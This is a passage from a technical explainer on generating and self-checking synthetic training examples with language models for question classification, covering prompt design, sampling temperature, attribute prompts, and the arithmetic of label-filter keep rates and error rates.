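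Sharpening works only if the model sometimes produces the answer it rates highest. Finding that answer takes 20 samples on average if its probability is 1 in 20, and a million if its probability is 1 in a million. The model must also tend to rate correct answers higher than incorrect ones. Selecting by probability sometimes made results worse, either because a weak model's ratings were unreliable or because the selection favoured short answers that skipped the reasoning.

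Sharpening helps a classifier less. With six classes, a program can compare all six probabilities directly, without a search. If the model gives "location" a probability of 0.6 and sharpening raises it to 0.95, the answer stays the same. If the correct answer is a person, sharpening has only made the model more confident in its mistake. Sumit and colleagues saw something similar in an experiment. Accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0% on the fifth of the questions where the model was most confident, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Sharpening is more likely to help when the model reasons through several steps before it chooses a class.

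### A test with three demonstrations

In *SELF-GUIDE*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) tested a procedure very similar to that of Patwa and colleagues. They gave Vicuna-7B an instruction and up to three labelled demonstrations. For classification tasks, the model wrote a text for a randomly chosen label and then labelled the text, with the demonstrations in its prompt. When the two labels differed, they kept the text and trained on the second label. They used simple rules to remove texts that contained greetings or other stray phrases, or whose length was more than two standard deviations from the demonstrations' average.

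They tuned the settings on one group of tasks and tested on another, using the same prompt template before and after training. In another version, they replaced the labels of the synthetic examples with random ones. The table gives accuracy in percent, except in its second column. Inference here means judging how two sentences are related, such as whether one follows from the other.

| Task | Answers without a valid label, before training | Prompting | Fine-tuning on three demonstrations | SELF-GUIDE with random labels | SELF-GUIDE |
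|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (IMPPRES) | 65% | 17.6 | 32.2 | 33.2 | 35.2 |
| Inference (SciTail) | 90% | 8.5 | 48.9 | 49.9 | 54.5 |
| Inference (SICK) | 98% | 0.5 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.1 |
| Sentiment (SICK) | 0% | 51.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Sentiment (IMDB) | 7% | 90.0 | 71.9 | 50.0 | 82.2 |
| Coreference | 25% | 29.1 | 45.4 | 44.5 | 44.7 |
| Part of speech | 28% | 35.1 | 49.9 | 50.0 | 50.7 |
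| **Average** | **45%** | **33.2** | **45.0** | **42.0** | **47.7** |

The average rose by 14.5 points, but training on random labels alone raised it by 8.8. Although random labels contain no information about which text belongs to which class, they show the model that it should answer with a class name. Before training, Vicuna often replied with something else, such as a complaint that the input was missing, but afterwards it always gave a valid label.

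Accuracy fell on the two tasks where Vicuna had almost always given a valid label before training. On SciTail, it had given a valid label for only about 10% of the texts and was right on 8.5% of all texts, so most of its valid answers were correct. After training, it labeled every text and was right on 54.5%. The texts it labeled at first may have been easy ones, but much of the gain clearly came from giving valid labels more often. On both SICK tasks, the results after training look like those of a model that gives nearly every text the same label.

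Correct labels still mattered on some tasks. On IMDB film reviews, SELF-GUIDE scored 82.2 with the model's own labels and 50.0 with random ones. On average, though, SELF-GUIDE beat fine-tuning on the three demonstrations by only 2.7 points. Patwa and colleagues found gains of 9 to 47 points over the equivalent baseline, using four examples per class and a check that discarded mismatches. *SELF-GUIDE* is therefore good evidence that self-written data can teach a model the form of an answer, but weaker evidence that it improves the model's judgement about classes.

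### Training without any human labels

More recent work has found larger improvements in judgement. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on their own labels for existing texts, with no human labels. Their program starts with about eight randomly labelled texts and adds or revises one label at a time. It scores a set of labels higher when the model can predict each label from all the others. It also penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same mathematics problem as correct. Without a penalty like this, giving every text the same label could score well.

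Unlike asking the model about each text separately, this method tends to expose a single wrong label, because the other labels make a different one more likely for that text. It resembles averaging among neighbours, except that the texts need to share a concept rather than wording.

On three classification tasks, the original models often did no better than guessing when prompted with only an instruction. After fine-tuning on its own labels, Llama 3 matched the same model trained on correct labels at judging solutions to mathematics problems. The 70-billion-parameter version also matched training on correct labels at spotting common misconceptions, but the 8-billion-parameter version fell somewhat short. Llama 3 did better than a model trained on labels from crowdworkers at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses.

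These results show that a model can be capable of classifying much more accurately than its ordinary answers suggest. They are weaker evidence about self-written text, since the program did not have to generate the inputs.

### When the model lacks the knowledge

Wen and colleagues also built a task on which their method should fail. They took pairs of poems and labelled the one that mentioned the sun as better, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. Its accuracy was no better than guessing, because it could label the pairs consistently by its own criteria for a good poem without favouring poems that mentioned the sun.

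All of these mechanisms work only if the model contains knowledge that is missing from its default answers. Context distillation needs a prompt that brings out this knowledge, averaging needs labels that are mostly right, and sharpening needs ratings that are higher for correct answers. Training on more self-written examples does not add knowledge the model lacks.

TREC suits this method because its categories, such as people, places and numbers, are ordinary concepts that a language model already has. A company may use categories that the model hasn't learned. For example, it might send refund requests above €200 to a separate team but have no labelled messages that mention an amount near that limit. The model may use €500 as the limit instead, write messages to match, and approve them in the check. One real, labelled message about a €250 refund could reveal this mistake, which more synthetic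 messages would only repeat.

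## Writing synthetic examples for each class

When a developer uses a model to write more location questions, the prompt and sampling method affect how many of the questions actually ask for a location and how much they differ from one another. The label check can later remove mislabeled questions, but it can't add kinds of questions that the model never wrote.

The barest prompt names only the class:

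> Write a question that asks for a location.

If the developer runs this prompt 100 times, the model will probably write many questions about capitals and famous landmarks, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" A few may mention a place but ask for something else, like "Who designed the Eiffel Tower?" Adding the four labelled location questions to the prompt makes the class clearer, but the model may then write questions that closely resemble those four.

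### Why variety runs out

Each time the developer runs the same prompt, the model draws from the same probabilities. Suppose half of the probability is spread over ten common questions, at 5% each, and the other half over 500 rarer ones, at 0.1% each. The expected number of different questions in *n* draws is

10 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ) + 500 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ).

This gives about 17 different questions in 21 draws but only about 105 in 210, so half of the larger set is repetition. Deleting exact duplicates still leaves rewordings, such as "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and "Where can you find the Eiffel Tower?"

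El-Hajjami and Salinesi (2025), in *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation*, cite one explanation for why models favour a few common answers. People who rate a model's outputs tend to prefer familiar text, so training on their ratings pushes the model towards typical answers.

Using a larger model may not make the wording of synthetic examples much more varied. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) compared human answers to general questions with answers from 12 models, which ranged from 7 billion to several hundred billion weights. As the amount of text grew, the number of distinct words rose much faster in the human answers than in the synthetic ones, whichever model wrote them. Larger models did not use significantly more varied wording than smaller ones.

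### Examples and descriptions in the prompt

Anikina and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of writing prompts, covering 11 languages, including English, German, Welsh and Telugu. The three tasks were recognising what a user wants from a voice assistant (ten classes), sorting sentences by topic (seven) and judging sentiment (two). Two sizes each of Llama 3 and Gemma 3 wrote 100 texts per class. They then trained XLM-R, a smaller multilingual network, on each set, tested it on real data and averaged the results over ten training runs.

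Some prompts contained ten real examples of the requested class, in English or the task's language. Some contained a short description of the class, which the larger Llama model had written from ten English examples. Some versions added the accept-or-reject check, which the researchers call revision.

The table gives the average macro F1 in percent. For each class, F1 combines the share of the class's texts that the classifier correctly identifies with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. Macro F1 is the average of these scores over the classes.

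| Training data | Intent | Topic | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real examples per class | 92.76 | 84.02 | 78.32 |
| Description only | 82.53 | 69.64 | 64.35 |
| English examples and description | 83.92 | 72.08 | 66.69 |
| English examples, with revision | 84.77 | 73.72 | 65.96 |
| Target-language examples | 85.25 | 72.15 | 68.77 |
| Target-language examples and description | 87.15 | 72.09 | 68.78 |
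| Target-language examples, with revision | 86.72 | 74.07 | 71.63 |
| Target-language examples and description, with revision | 87.74 | 73.04 | 68.57 |

Examples helped on every task. Adding target-language examples to a description raised the score by 2 to 5 points. Adding a description to the examples helped only with intent classification, where the class names are terse labels such as "datetime_convert". Names like "politics" and "sports" are clear enough without a description.

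The class descriptions may have caused some errors. The "entertainment" description lists travel as a subject, although travel is another of the seven classes. The negative sentiment description mentions work, relationships and personal struggles, but the Romanian test set consists of product reviews. A model that follows such a description may write texts that are correctly labelled but unlike those the classifier will have to classify.

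When the prompt held only target-language examples, revision added 1.5 points on intent, 1.9 on topic and 2.9 on sentiment. When the prompt also held a description, revision added 0.6 points on intent and 0.9 on topic, and left the sentiment score almost unchanged (68.78 before, 68.57 after). That score is an average across languages, and the description's effect varied widely among them. With revision, including the description lowered the sentiment score by 17 points in Welsh, 12 in English and 10 in Swahili, but raised it slightly in six other languages.

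Even with the best prompt for each task, classifiers trained on synthetic examples scored lower on average than those trained on real data, by 5 points on intent, 10 on topic and 7 on sentiment. The real training sets had 100 labelled examples per class, while the prompts used ten. The averages do not include a classifier trained on the ten real examples alone, so they do not show how much the synthetic text adds to those examples.

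The gap between synthetic and real data also varied by language, from about 3 points in German to 12 in Welsh with the best prompt for each. The smallest Gemma model rejected 65% of its own Welsh topic texts, compared with 13% of its English ones. The size of the generator mattered less. At its best, the larger Llama model had a gap of 5.6 points and the smaller one 6.8. Anikina and colleagues varied the amount of data only in Azerbaijani and Welsh. In both, the benefit of synthetic text levelled off at around 50 to 60 texts per class, while more real data generally kept helping.

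All of these prompts, like those of Patwa and colleagues, showed examples of the requested class only. A prompt can instead show examples of every class, as in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy* (Chung, Kamar and Amershi, 2023), which used one example per class. In that study, starting from real examples rather than none made both the labels and the trained classifiers more accurate, and sometimes made the texts slightly more varied. Neither group compared prompts that show one class with prompts that show every class. Examples of other classes could help the model distinguish location questions from person questions, but they make the prompt longer, and the model may imitate an example from the wrong class.

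### Temperature and wrong labels

Raising the temperature is the easiest way to get more varied text. At temperature *T*, the program raises each word's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the model starts a location question with "Where" with probability 0.80, "What" with 0.15 and "Which" with 0.05. "Where" then starts 99.6% of the questions at a temperature of 0.3, and still starts 72% at 1.3. A higher temperature also makes unsuitable words more likely at every step of the sentence.

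Chung and colleagues measured how temperature affects the variety and label accuracy of texts GPT-3 generated for eight classification tasks, using temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3. They also tried logit suppression, which lowers the probability of words that have already appeared often in the generated data. Raising the temperature and suppressing logits both made the texts more varied and the labels less accurate, and suppression had the larger effect on both. Either method improved the classifiers trained on the data, but adding suppression to a high temperature didn't improve them further.

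They then corrected the labels to measure how much the errors had lowered accuracy. With both methods in use, correcting every wrong label raised the classifiers' accuracy by 14.4 points. Using both methods instead of neither raised accuracy by 17.8 points with corrected labels, but by only 9.4 points without the correction. Wrong labels had therefore reduced the benefit of variety by almost half.

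For most tasks, a classifier trained on plenty of real data made the corrections in place of a human. A developer with 24 labelled questions has no such classifier, and the model's own check would correct less. But a person might not need to read every text. Chung and colleagues corrected a sample of 180 texts and trained simple classifiers to extend the corrections to the rest. The final classifiers then did better than GPT-3 with examples in its prompt. Removing texts that fitted no class did not consistently improve the results.

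In *Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Settings via Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Kaddour and Liu (2023) found that a temperature of 0.8 worked best for writing new examples and 0.1 for labelling existing ones. When labelling, the developer wants the most probable class every time, so random variation only adds errors.

### Several texts at once, and paraphrases

A model that writes one question per prompt may repeat itself because its earlier questions aren't in the context. Asking for 20 questions in a single prompt lets it avoid repeats, since each new question is written with the previous ones in context.

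El-Hajjami and Salinesi tested this with GPT-4.1 nano on four tasks in classifying software requirements. They generated 500 texts per class, either one or 20 at a time, and trained BERT on each set. Generating 20 at a time reduced phrase repetition and the average similarity between texts by roughly a quarter. F1 on real requirements rose on all four tasks, by between 6 and 44 points. The largest gain was in detecting security requirements, where F1 went from 0.33 to 0.76. An F1 of 0.33 is very poor for a two-class task, so much of that gain came from replacing a bad dataset.

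They also had the model revise its own prompt over several rounds to make the texts in each batch as different from one another as possible. This made the wording more varied on every task, but the resulting classifiers improved on some tasks and got worse on others. The search rewarded only difference, so a revised prompt could produce texts that no longer fit their class.

Another option is to paraphrase the labelled examples. "In what place is Mount Etna?" has the same answer as "Where is Mount Etna?", so the label is likely to stay correct. But paraphrases of four questions still cover only four subjects. New questions can cover more, but their labels are more likely to be wrong.

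### Attribute prompts

An attribute prompt tells the model what kind of example to write as well as which class it should belong to:

> Write a question that asks for a location.
>
> - Subject: rivers
> - Form: does not begin with "Where"
> - Length: 10 to 15 words
> - Style: a schoolchild's homework

The model might write "Which country does the Danube flow through just before it reaches the sea?" If the developer lists five subjects, three forms, two lengths and two styles, there are 60 combinations, enough for each of the 21 synthetic location questions to follow a different one. The program picks the combinations at random.

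Attributes can also produce wrong labels. A request about rivers may lead to "How long is the Nile?", which asks for a number, and one about explorers may lead to a question that asks for a person. These errors are likely to cluster under particular subjects rather than occur at random.

*Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) tested attribute prompts with ChatGPT on four topic datasets, each with 23 to 50 classes, using no labelled examples. ChatGPT suggested the attributes and their values, and people selected the best. For news stories, the attributes were subtopic, length, style and location, whose values gave 600 combinations per class.

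Some subtopics fitted more than one class. For the class "economy", ChatGPT proposed the effect of trade tariffs on manufacturers, which also suits "international business". To remove such cases, the researchers had ChatGPT name the five classes most similar to each class, then dropped any subtopic that ChatGPT judged relevant to one of those five. The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy after training on equal amounts of each kind of data.

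| Training data | News | Amazon reviews | Reddit | StackExchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 75.5 | 57.3 | 53.5 | 42.9 |
| Attribute prompt, all subtopics | 80.4 | 61.7 | 61.2 | 45.9 |
| Attribute prompt, ambiguous subtopics removed | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.3 | 49.0 |
| Real examples | 83.8 | 82.2 | 84.2 | 67.6 |

Attribute prompts raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points once the ambiguous subtopics were removed. They also matched the bare prompt's results at 5% of the cost of querying ChatGPT. Raising the temperature of the bare prompt did not significantly improve its results.

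Much of this benefit came from the variation itself. When Yu and colleagues fixed one attribute, such as style, and varied the others, accuracy usually fell. A fixed prompt that combined the best value of each attribute did significantly worse than choosing values at random.

Yu and colleagues argue that lack of variety was a bigger problem than wrong labels on these datasets. Three existing methods, designed largely to cope with poor synthetic data, raised accuracy by less than 2 points over the bare prompt on the two datasets tested. Adding attribute prompts to those methods raised it by a further 4 to 10 points. Variety may not be the bigger problem on TREC, where a quarter of Vicuna's unfiltered questions had the wrong label.

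Even with attributes, the synthetic texts were less varied than real ones. The average similarity between Reddit posts of the same class, where 1 means identical, fell from 0.82 with the bare prompt to 0.47 with attributes, but was 0.26 for real posts. With attributes, the vocabulary of the news stories grew only from 20,600 to 21,400 words, compared with 70,800 in the real ones.

An even spread of attributes is not necessarily realistic. When the model wrote news stories from the bare prompt, an automatic classifier placed 68% of them in North America and under 1% in Africa. Attribute prompts evened out the regional spread, but the real stories also came largely from North America.

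The rule for removing subtopics would not work for the developer's task. TREC's classes are kinds of answer, and almost any subject can go with any of them. The answer to a question about a river, for example, can be a place, a number or a person. Using the same list of subjects for all six classes would make more sense. If only the location questions mention rivers, the classifier may learn to label any question about a river as a location question.

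### Fine-tuning the generator first

A developer can fine-tune the generator on real examples instead of putting them in the prompt. LAMBADA did this with GPT-2 in 2019. Kaddour and Liu did the same with GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, and then trained a much smaller classifier on both the real and generated examples. For comparison, they also had the fine-tuned model label real, unlabelled texts.

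| Task | Real labelled examples | Accuracy, real examples only | With generated examples | With real texts labelled by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-assistant requests (SLURP) | about 115 | 44.0 | 54.3 | 76.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | about 94 | 62.8 | 69.0 | 79.7 |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 125 | 60.7 | 66.8 | 83.2 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 51 | 57.5 | 63.4 | 71.5 |

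Generated examples added 6 to 10 points. Labelling real texts added 14 to 32 on the same tasks, although the researchers usually used more labelled texts than generated ones. On RTE, where the amounts were equal and the comparison is therefore fair, the labelled texts were better by 16 points. A developer who can collect questions, even unlabelled ones, should probably start with those.

These results do not show how much the fine-tuning contributed, because Kaddour and Liu compared the generated data only with using no generated data, and not with data from the same generator before fine-tuning. Even their smallest real dataset was twice the size of the developer's, and a generator fine-tuned on only 24 questions could simply learn to reproduce them.

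### One generator or several

A developer could get more varied questions by using several models, but the benefit depends on how different the models are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan, and collected 50 responses from each model to every request. They measured similarity by comparing lists of numbers that represent each response's meaning. For 79% of the requests, a single model's responses had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were almost as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82.

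Those figures exaggerate the problem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that two responses to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, because they share a subject and a format. Some repetition remained after they allowed for this. Fifteen newer models wrote 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% of which compared it to a river.

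They also tried rewording the request, for example by telling the model to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The responses scored as much more varied, and the most common idea appeared less often, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Because a similarity score can improve when only the wording has changed, a developer should read a sample of the questions and count their subjects and forms.

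*One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared using one model with using several, drawing on 35 models to write YouTube comments. Some prompts also specified an aspect of the discussion, such as technical comparisons or jokes. Using several models made the comments more varied in meaning, but specifying aspects for a single model increased variety more. Doing both was only slightly better than specifying aspects alone, and changing a single model's sampling settings made little difference. Each added model helped less than the one before, and models from the same company wrote more similar comments than models from different companies.

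Tripto and colleagues then trained classifiers to recognise emotions in real comments. Macro F1 was 0.63 with comments from one model and 0.62 with comments from several. With aspects, it was 0.64 in both cases, the same as with human comments. More variety could improve the results only slightly because the plainest synthetic comments already almost matched human ones. There was much more room for improvement on the topic datasets of Yu and colleagues, where classifiers trained on data from the bare prompt scored 8 to 31 points lower than those trained on real data.

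## How the label check removes or adds errors

More varied questions tend to include more wrong labels, so the label check has more errors to remove. On TREC, the check removed more of them than its accuracy would suggest. Patwa and colleagues found wrong labels on 26% of Vicuna's questions before filtering and 4% afterwards, even though Vicuna classified only 60% of real TREC questions correctly with the same kind of prompt. Simple arithmetic explains how a classifier that is wrong 40% of the time can remove most of the errors, and when it would fail to.

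### The keep-rate formula

The result of the check depends on *p*, the label error rate before the check, and on two keep rates. The check keeps a correctly labelled example with probability *φ* (phi) and a wrongly labelled one with probability *ψ* (psi).

Out of all the examples, a share *pψ* are wrong and survive, and a share (1 − *p*)*φ* are correct and survive. So

share kept = *pψ* + (1 − *p*)*φ*

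error rate among kept examples = *pψ* / (*pψ* + (1 − *p*)*φ*).

The ratio of wrong examples to correct ones starts at *p*/(1 − *p*), and the check multiplies it by *ψ*/*φ*. If *ψ* is below *φ*, the error rate falls. If the two are equal, as when a developer discards examples at random, the dataset shrinks and the error rate stays the same. If *ψ* is above *φ*, the error rate rises even though the check creates no wrong labels, because it discards a larger share of the correct examples than of the wrong ones.

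A check with a high *φ* may lower the error rate only slightly. If 26.4% of the examples are wrong, a lenient check that keeps 95% of the correct examples and 90% of the wrong ones lowers the error rate to 25.4%.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the drop in the error rate the "verifier gain". To test whether it predicts real improvements, they paired each of 12 models as a solver with each of the same 12 as a checker. The solver made up to ten attempts at each problem, stopping when the checker accepted an answer. Pairs with a larger predicted gain improved more, and the prediction was more accurate with ten attempts than with three.

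### A worked example on TREC

Patwa and colleagues did not measure the keep rates, so the following calculation is an illustration based on their figures, not one of their results.

Suppose Vicuna writes 1,000 questions and 264 of them have the wrong label, the same share as the 33 out of 125 in the hand count. Suppose also that when it checks a question, it picks the true class 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other five classes at random, whether or not the original label was wrong.

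In the check, Vicuna picks a question's true class 60% of the time and each of the other five classes 8% of the time. A correctly labelled question stays in the dataset whenever Vicuna picks the true class, so *φ* is 0.60. A wrongly labelled question stays only if Vicuna picks the same wrong class as the intended label, so *ψ* is 0.08. For example, Vicuna wrote "Who is called the Father of Geometry?" as a location question. Its true class is "person", but it stays in the dataset only if Vicuna picks "location" in the check.

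| | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled | 736 | 442 |
| Wrongly labelled | 264 | 21 |
| Total | 1,000 | 463 |
| Error rate | 26.4% | 4.6% |

The check keeps 46% of the questions, and 4.6% of those are wrong, close to the 4% that Patwa and colleagues found by hand.

The checker does so well because most of its mistakes only remove good questions. When it misclassifies a correctly labelled question, the program discards a usable example. When it misclassifies a wrongly labelled one, it usually picks a class that still differs from the label, so the program discards that question too. An error gets through only if the checker picks the same wrong class as the label. The drawback is that the program discards 294 correctly labelled questions, and the developer has to generate about 45 questions per class to fill a quota of 21.

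### Why two classes are harder

With two classes, every mistake the checker makes on a wrongly labelled example agrees with the intended label, because no other wrong class exists. If the checker's accuracy is *a*, then *φ* = *a* and *ψ* = 1 − *a*, so

*ψ*/*φ* = (1 − *a*)/*a*.

If the checker is right 60% of the time, this ratio is 0.67, and the check lowers an error rate of 26.4% only to 19%. To lower it to 4.6%, the checker would have to be right 88% of the time.

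With *k* classes and mistakes spread evenly across the wrong ones, the ratio is (1 − *a*)/((*k* − 1)*a*). At the same accuracy and starting error rate, the final error rate would be 7% with four classes and 0.5% with 50. Error rates on real tasks do not fall this neatly, because with 50 classes the model will usually make more mistakes in both writing and checking examples.

Having more classes helps the check remove errors only if mistakes are spread among them. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019) derived this for cleaning existing datasets in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*. They trained a network on half of the data, used it to label the other half, and kept the examples where its label matched the given one. They argued that a network that fits noisy data closely will be wrong as often as the labels it learned from, and they assumed that the two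 sets of mistakes were independent. For six classes and an initial error rate of 26.4%, their formula gives an error rate of 2.5% among the kept examples if mistakes are spread evenly. If all the mistakes on a class go to one other class, the rate is 11.4%, the same as with two classes.

TREC questions probably fall in between. A question about the founder of Rome could be mistaken for a question about a location, but hardly for one about an abbreviation. Even different models tend to give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

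### When the checker repeats the generator's mistake

The calculation also assumed that Vicuna's mistake in writing a question had no effect on how it classified the question later. This is doubtful when one model does both jobs. If Vicuna treats "Who founded Rome?" as a location question because it names a city, it may do so both when writing the question and when classifying it.

Let *c* be the probability that the checker repeats the generator's mistake. Otherwise it classifies the question as before, with an 8% chance of picking the intended label. Then

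*ψ* = *c* + 0.08(1 − *c*).

With *p* at 0.264 and *φ* still at 0.60, the results are:

| Probability of repeating the mistake (*c*) | *ψ* | Share kept | Error rate among kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 46% | 4.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 49% | 9.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 52% | 15.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 58% | 24.4% |
| 0.57 | 0.60 | 60% | 26.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 66% | 32.8% |

If the model repeats one mistake in ten when it checks its labels, the final error rate doubles. Near *c* = 0.57, the check no longer helps, and at 0.8 it raises the error rate to about 33%. The share of questions kept also rises down the table, so a developer who looked only at that share might mistake the worst check for the best.

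Repeated mistakes also change which errors remain. At *c* = 0.5, the checker repeats 132 of the 264 mistakes, and all of those questions stay in the data, along with about 11 of the other 132. The error rate barely changes, but the share of errors that are repeated mistakes rises from half to 93%. If these mistakes share a form, as questions like "Who founded Rome?" do, the remaining label noise is more patterned than before, so the check could slightly lower the error rate and still make the data more harmful to train on.

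The model probably repeats some of its mistakes when it checks its own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models checking answers to questions about medical images were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves. On TREC, though, hand counts show that the ratio of wrong to correct questions fell from 33/92 to 5/120, so *ψ*/*φ* was about 0.12. Even at the least favourable ends of the plausible ranges for the two counts, *ψ*/*φ* is about 0.4, well below 1, the value at which a check stops helping.

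### Weak points in the calculation

The close match between 4.6% and the 4% in the hand count is not evidence that Vicuna's mistakes were independent. The 60% accuracy was measured on real TREC questions, and Vicuna may be better or worse at classifying questions it wrote itself. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) found that test questions written by language models were often valid but easier for models to answer than human-written ones. Suppose Vicuna classified 90% of its own questions correctly. If its mistakes were independent, only 0.8% of the kept questions would be wrong, so the 4% in the hand count would mean that it had repeated about 9% of its mistakes.

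Accuracy may also differ between the two groups of questions. Wrongly labelled questions are often borderline cases, which are harder to classify than clear ones. Using a single accuracy figure for both groups would then make *φ* and *ψ* too low.

The table also holds *φ* at 0.60 as *c* rises. But a model that repeats its mistakes may also be unusually likely to accept its correct questions, because it applies the same idea of each class both times. If *φ* were 0.95 at *c* = 0.5, with *ψ* still at 0.54, the final error rate would be 17% instead of 24%. Similarity between generator and checker increases the final error rate only to the extent that it raises *ψ* relative to *φ*.

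The check can fail for one class even if it works well on average. If Vicuna labelled almost every question that mentions a place as "location", the check would keep nearly all the questions wrongly labelled "location". Those questions would then fill the quota for that class.

### How many wrong labels training can tolerate

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, used the same *p*, *φ* and *ψ* to study how many wrong labels a classifier can tolerate. They proved that in a simplified setting there is a breakdown point,

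*p*\* = 1/(1 + *ψ*/*φ*).

If the label error rate before the check is below *p*\*, the trained classifier agrees with the best possible classifier on every example. If it is above *p*\*, the classifier learns the exact opposite of the true labels.

The breakdown point is the value of *p* at which half of the kept labels are wrong. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones when (1 − *p*)*φ* is greater than *pψ*, or equivalently when *p* < 1/(1 + *ψ*/*φ*). With no check, *ψ* equals *φ* and the breakdown point is 0.5. With a perfect check, *ψ* is zero and the breakdown point is 1. In the TREC example, it is 0.88 if mistakes are independent and 0.42 if the checker repeats 80% of them.

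The theorem applies to a linear classifier trained on unlimited synthetic examples from two equally common classes. It also requires every pair of examples from the same class to be about equally similar. This rules out patterned noise, because mislabelled examples can't resemble each other more than they resemble the rest of their class. Under these conditions, the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones everywhere, even if 49% of the kept labels are wrong.

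Real training sets are small and their errors often cluster, so the check affects accuracy even when the error rate is well below the breakdown point. TREC's error rate of 26% is below 0.5, so applied directly, the theorem would predict perfect results with or without filtering. But accuracy was 11 points higher with filtering. The breakdown point is more useful for comparing two checks than for predicting a classifier's accuracy.

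Later theory has relaxed some of these conditions. *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data* (El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues, 2024) found the same critical value when the number of examples is limited relative to the number of features, but accuracy declines gradually around it instead of switching suddenly. The paper also found that accuracy falls when the synthetic examples themselves differ from real ones, even if every label is correct. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that treating synthetic data as real examples with noisy labels ignores how a generator's mistakes depend on the text. In their own model, where the checker has biases, one round of checking and retraining can help, but over many rounds the trained model drifts towards the checker's judgments.

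The keep rates also don't account for the effect of training on fewer examples. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) shows that in linear regression, a stricter check can make predictions worse because it changes which examples remain and how many.

The comparison between *φ* and *ψ* matters in reinforcement learning too, where a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed rewards from an unreliable checker in *Rate or Fate?* and found that the outcome depends on the sign of *φ* − *ψ*. If it is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and the checker's errors only slow this down. If it is zero, nothing improves, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. They saw the same pattern when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code and added artificial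 errors to the rewards. But filtering a dataset applies the ratio *ψ*/*φ* only once, so a check that is barely better than chance will leave most of the errors in place.

### An experiment with a controlled check

Feng and colleagues tested the breakdown point outside their simplified setting by training networks to predict the eigenvalues of a matrix. A program can calculate these numbers exactly, so the researchers could set the keep rates themselves. They trained a small network on 200,000 matrices with their correct eigenvalues, then used it to predict the eigenvalues of millions of new matrices. Their check kept every prediction within 1% of the truth, so *φ* was 1, and kept a chosen share of the others, which set *ψ*. They then trained a new network from scratch on the kept predictions.

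Without a check, the new network did worse than the first network, which had generated its data, even with 10 million training examples, 50 times as many as the first network had. With a perfect check, accuracy nearly doubled. Between these extremes, accuracy rose as the check improved. With 10 million examples, the new network overtook the first when *p*\* was about 0.65, which means the check kept 54% of the wrong predictions.

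Feng and colleagues describe 0.65 as close to the first network's error rate, as the theorem would suggest. But their results show that network was only 20% accurate at the same 1% tolerance, an error rate of 80%. The keep-rate formula then implies that about 68% of the kept predictions were wrong. In a two-class task, a classifier trained on such data would learn the opposite of the correct labels. When the answer is a matrix, there are countless possible wrong answers, so a network may still learn the correct one without a majority if the wrong ones are scattered.

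This is good evidence that training improves as *ψ*/*φ* falls, but we can't learn anything from it about repeated mistakes, because the check let wrong predictions through at random.

They also tested whether the first network could pick a correct answer from among its own, and it usually could not. A search produced 50 candidate answers for each matrix. At least one candidate was correct for 60% of the matrices, but the candidate that the network rated most probable was correct for only 19%, slightly below the 20% it achieved without the search.

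### When a model selected its own summaries better than a stronger one

A second experiment seems to contradict the worry about models checking themselves. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with professionally written summaries. They then used it to summarise every article in the collection and selected the best summaries in three ways:

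- **By comparison with the human summaries.** They kept those that shared the most words with the professional version.
- **By Llama-3.** They fine-tuned this stronger model on the whole collection and kept the summaries to which it gave the highest probability.
- **By Llama-2 itself.** They kept the summaries to which the generator gave the highest probability.

Each selection kept 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the summaries and was used to train a fresh copy of Llama-2. Selecting summaries by comparing them with the human ones worked best, and at 12.5% it beat training on the full collection of human summaries. Llama-2's selection also produced a better model than the original generator. Llama-3's selection did about as well as choosing at random, although Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2.

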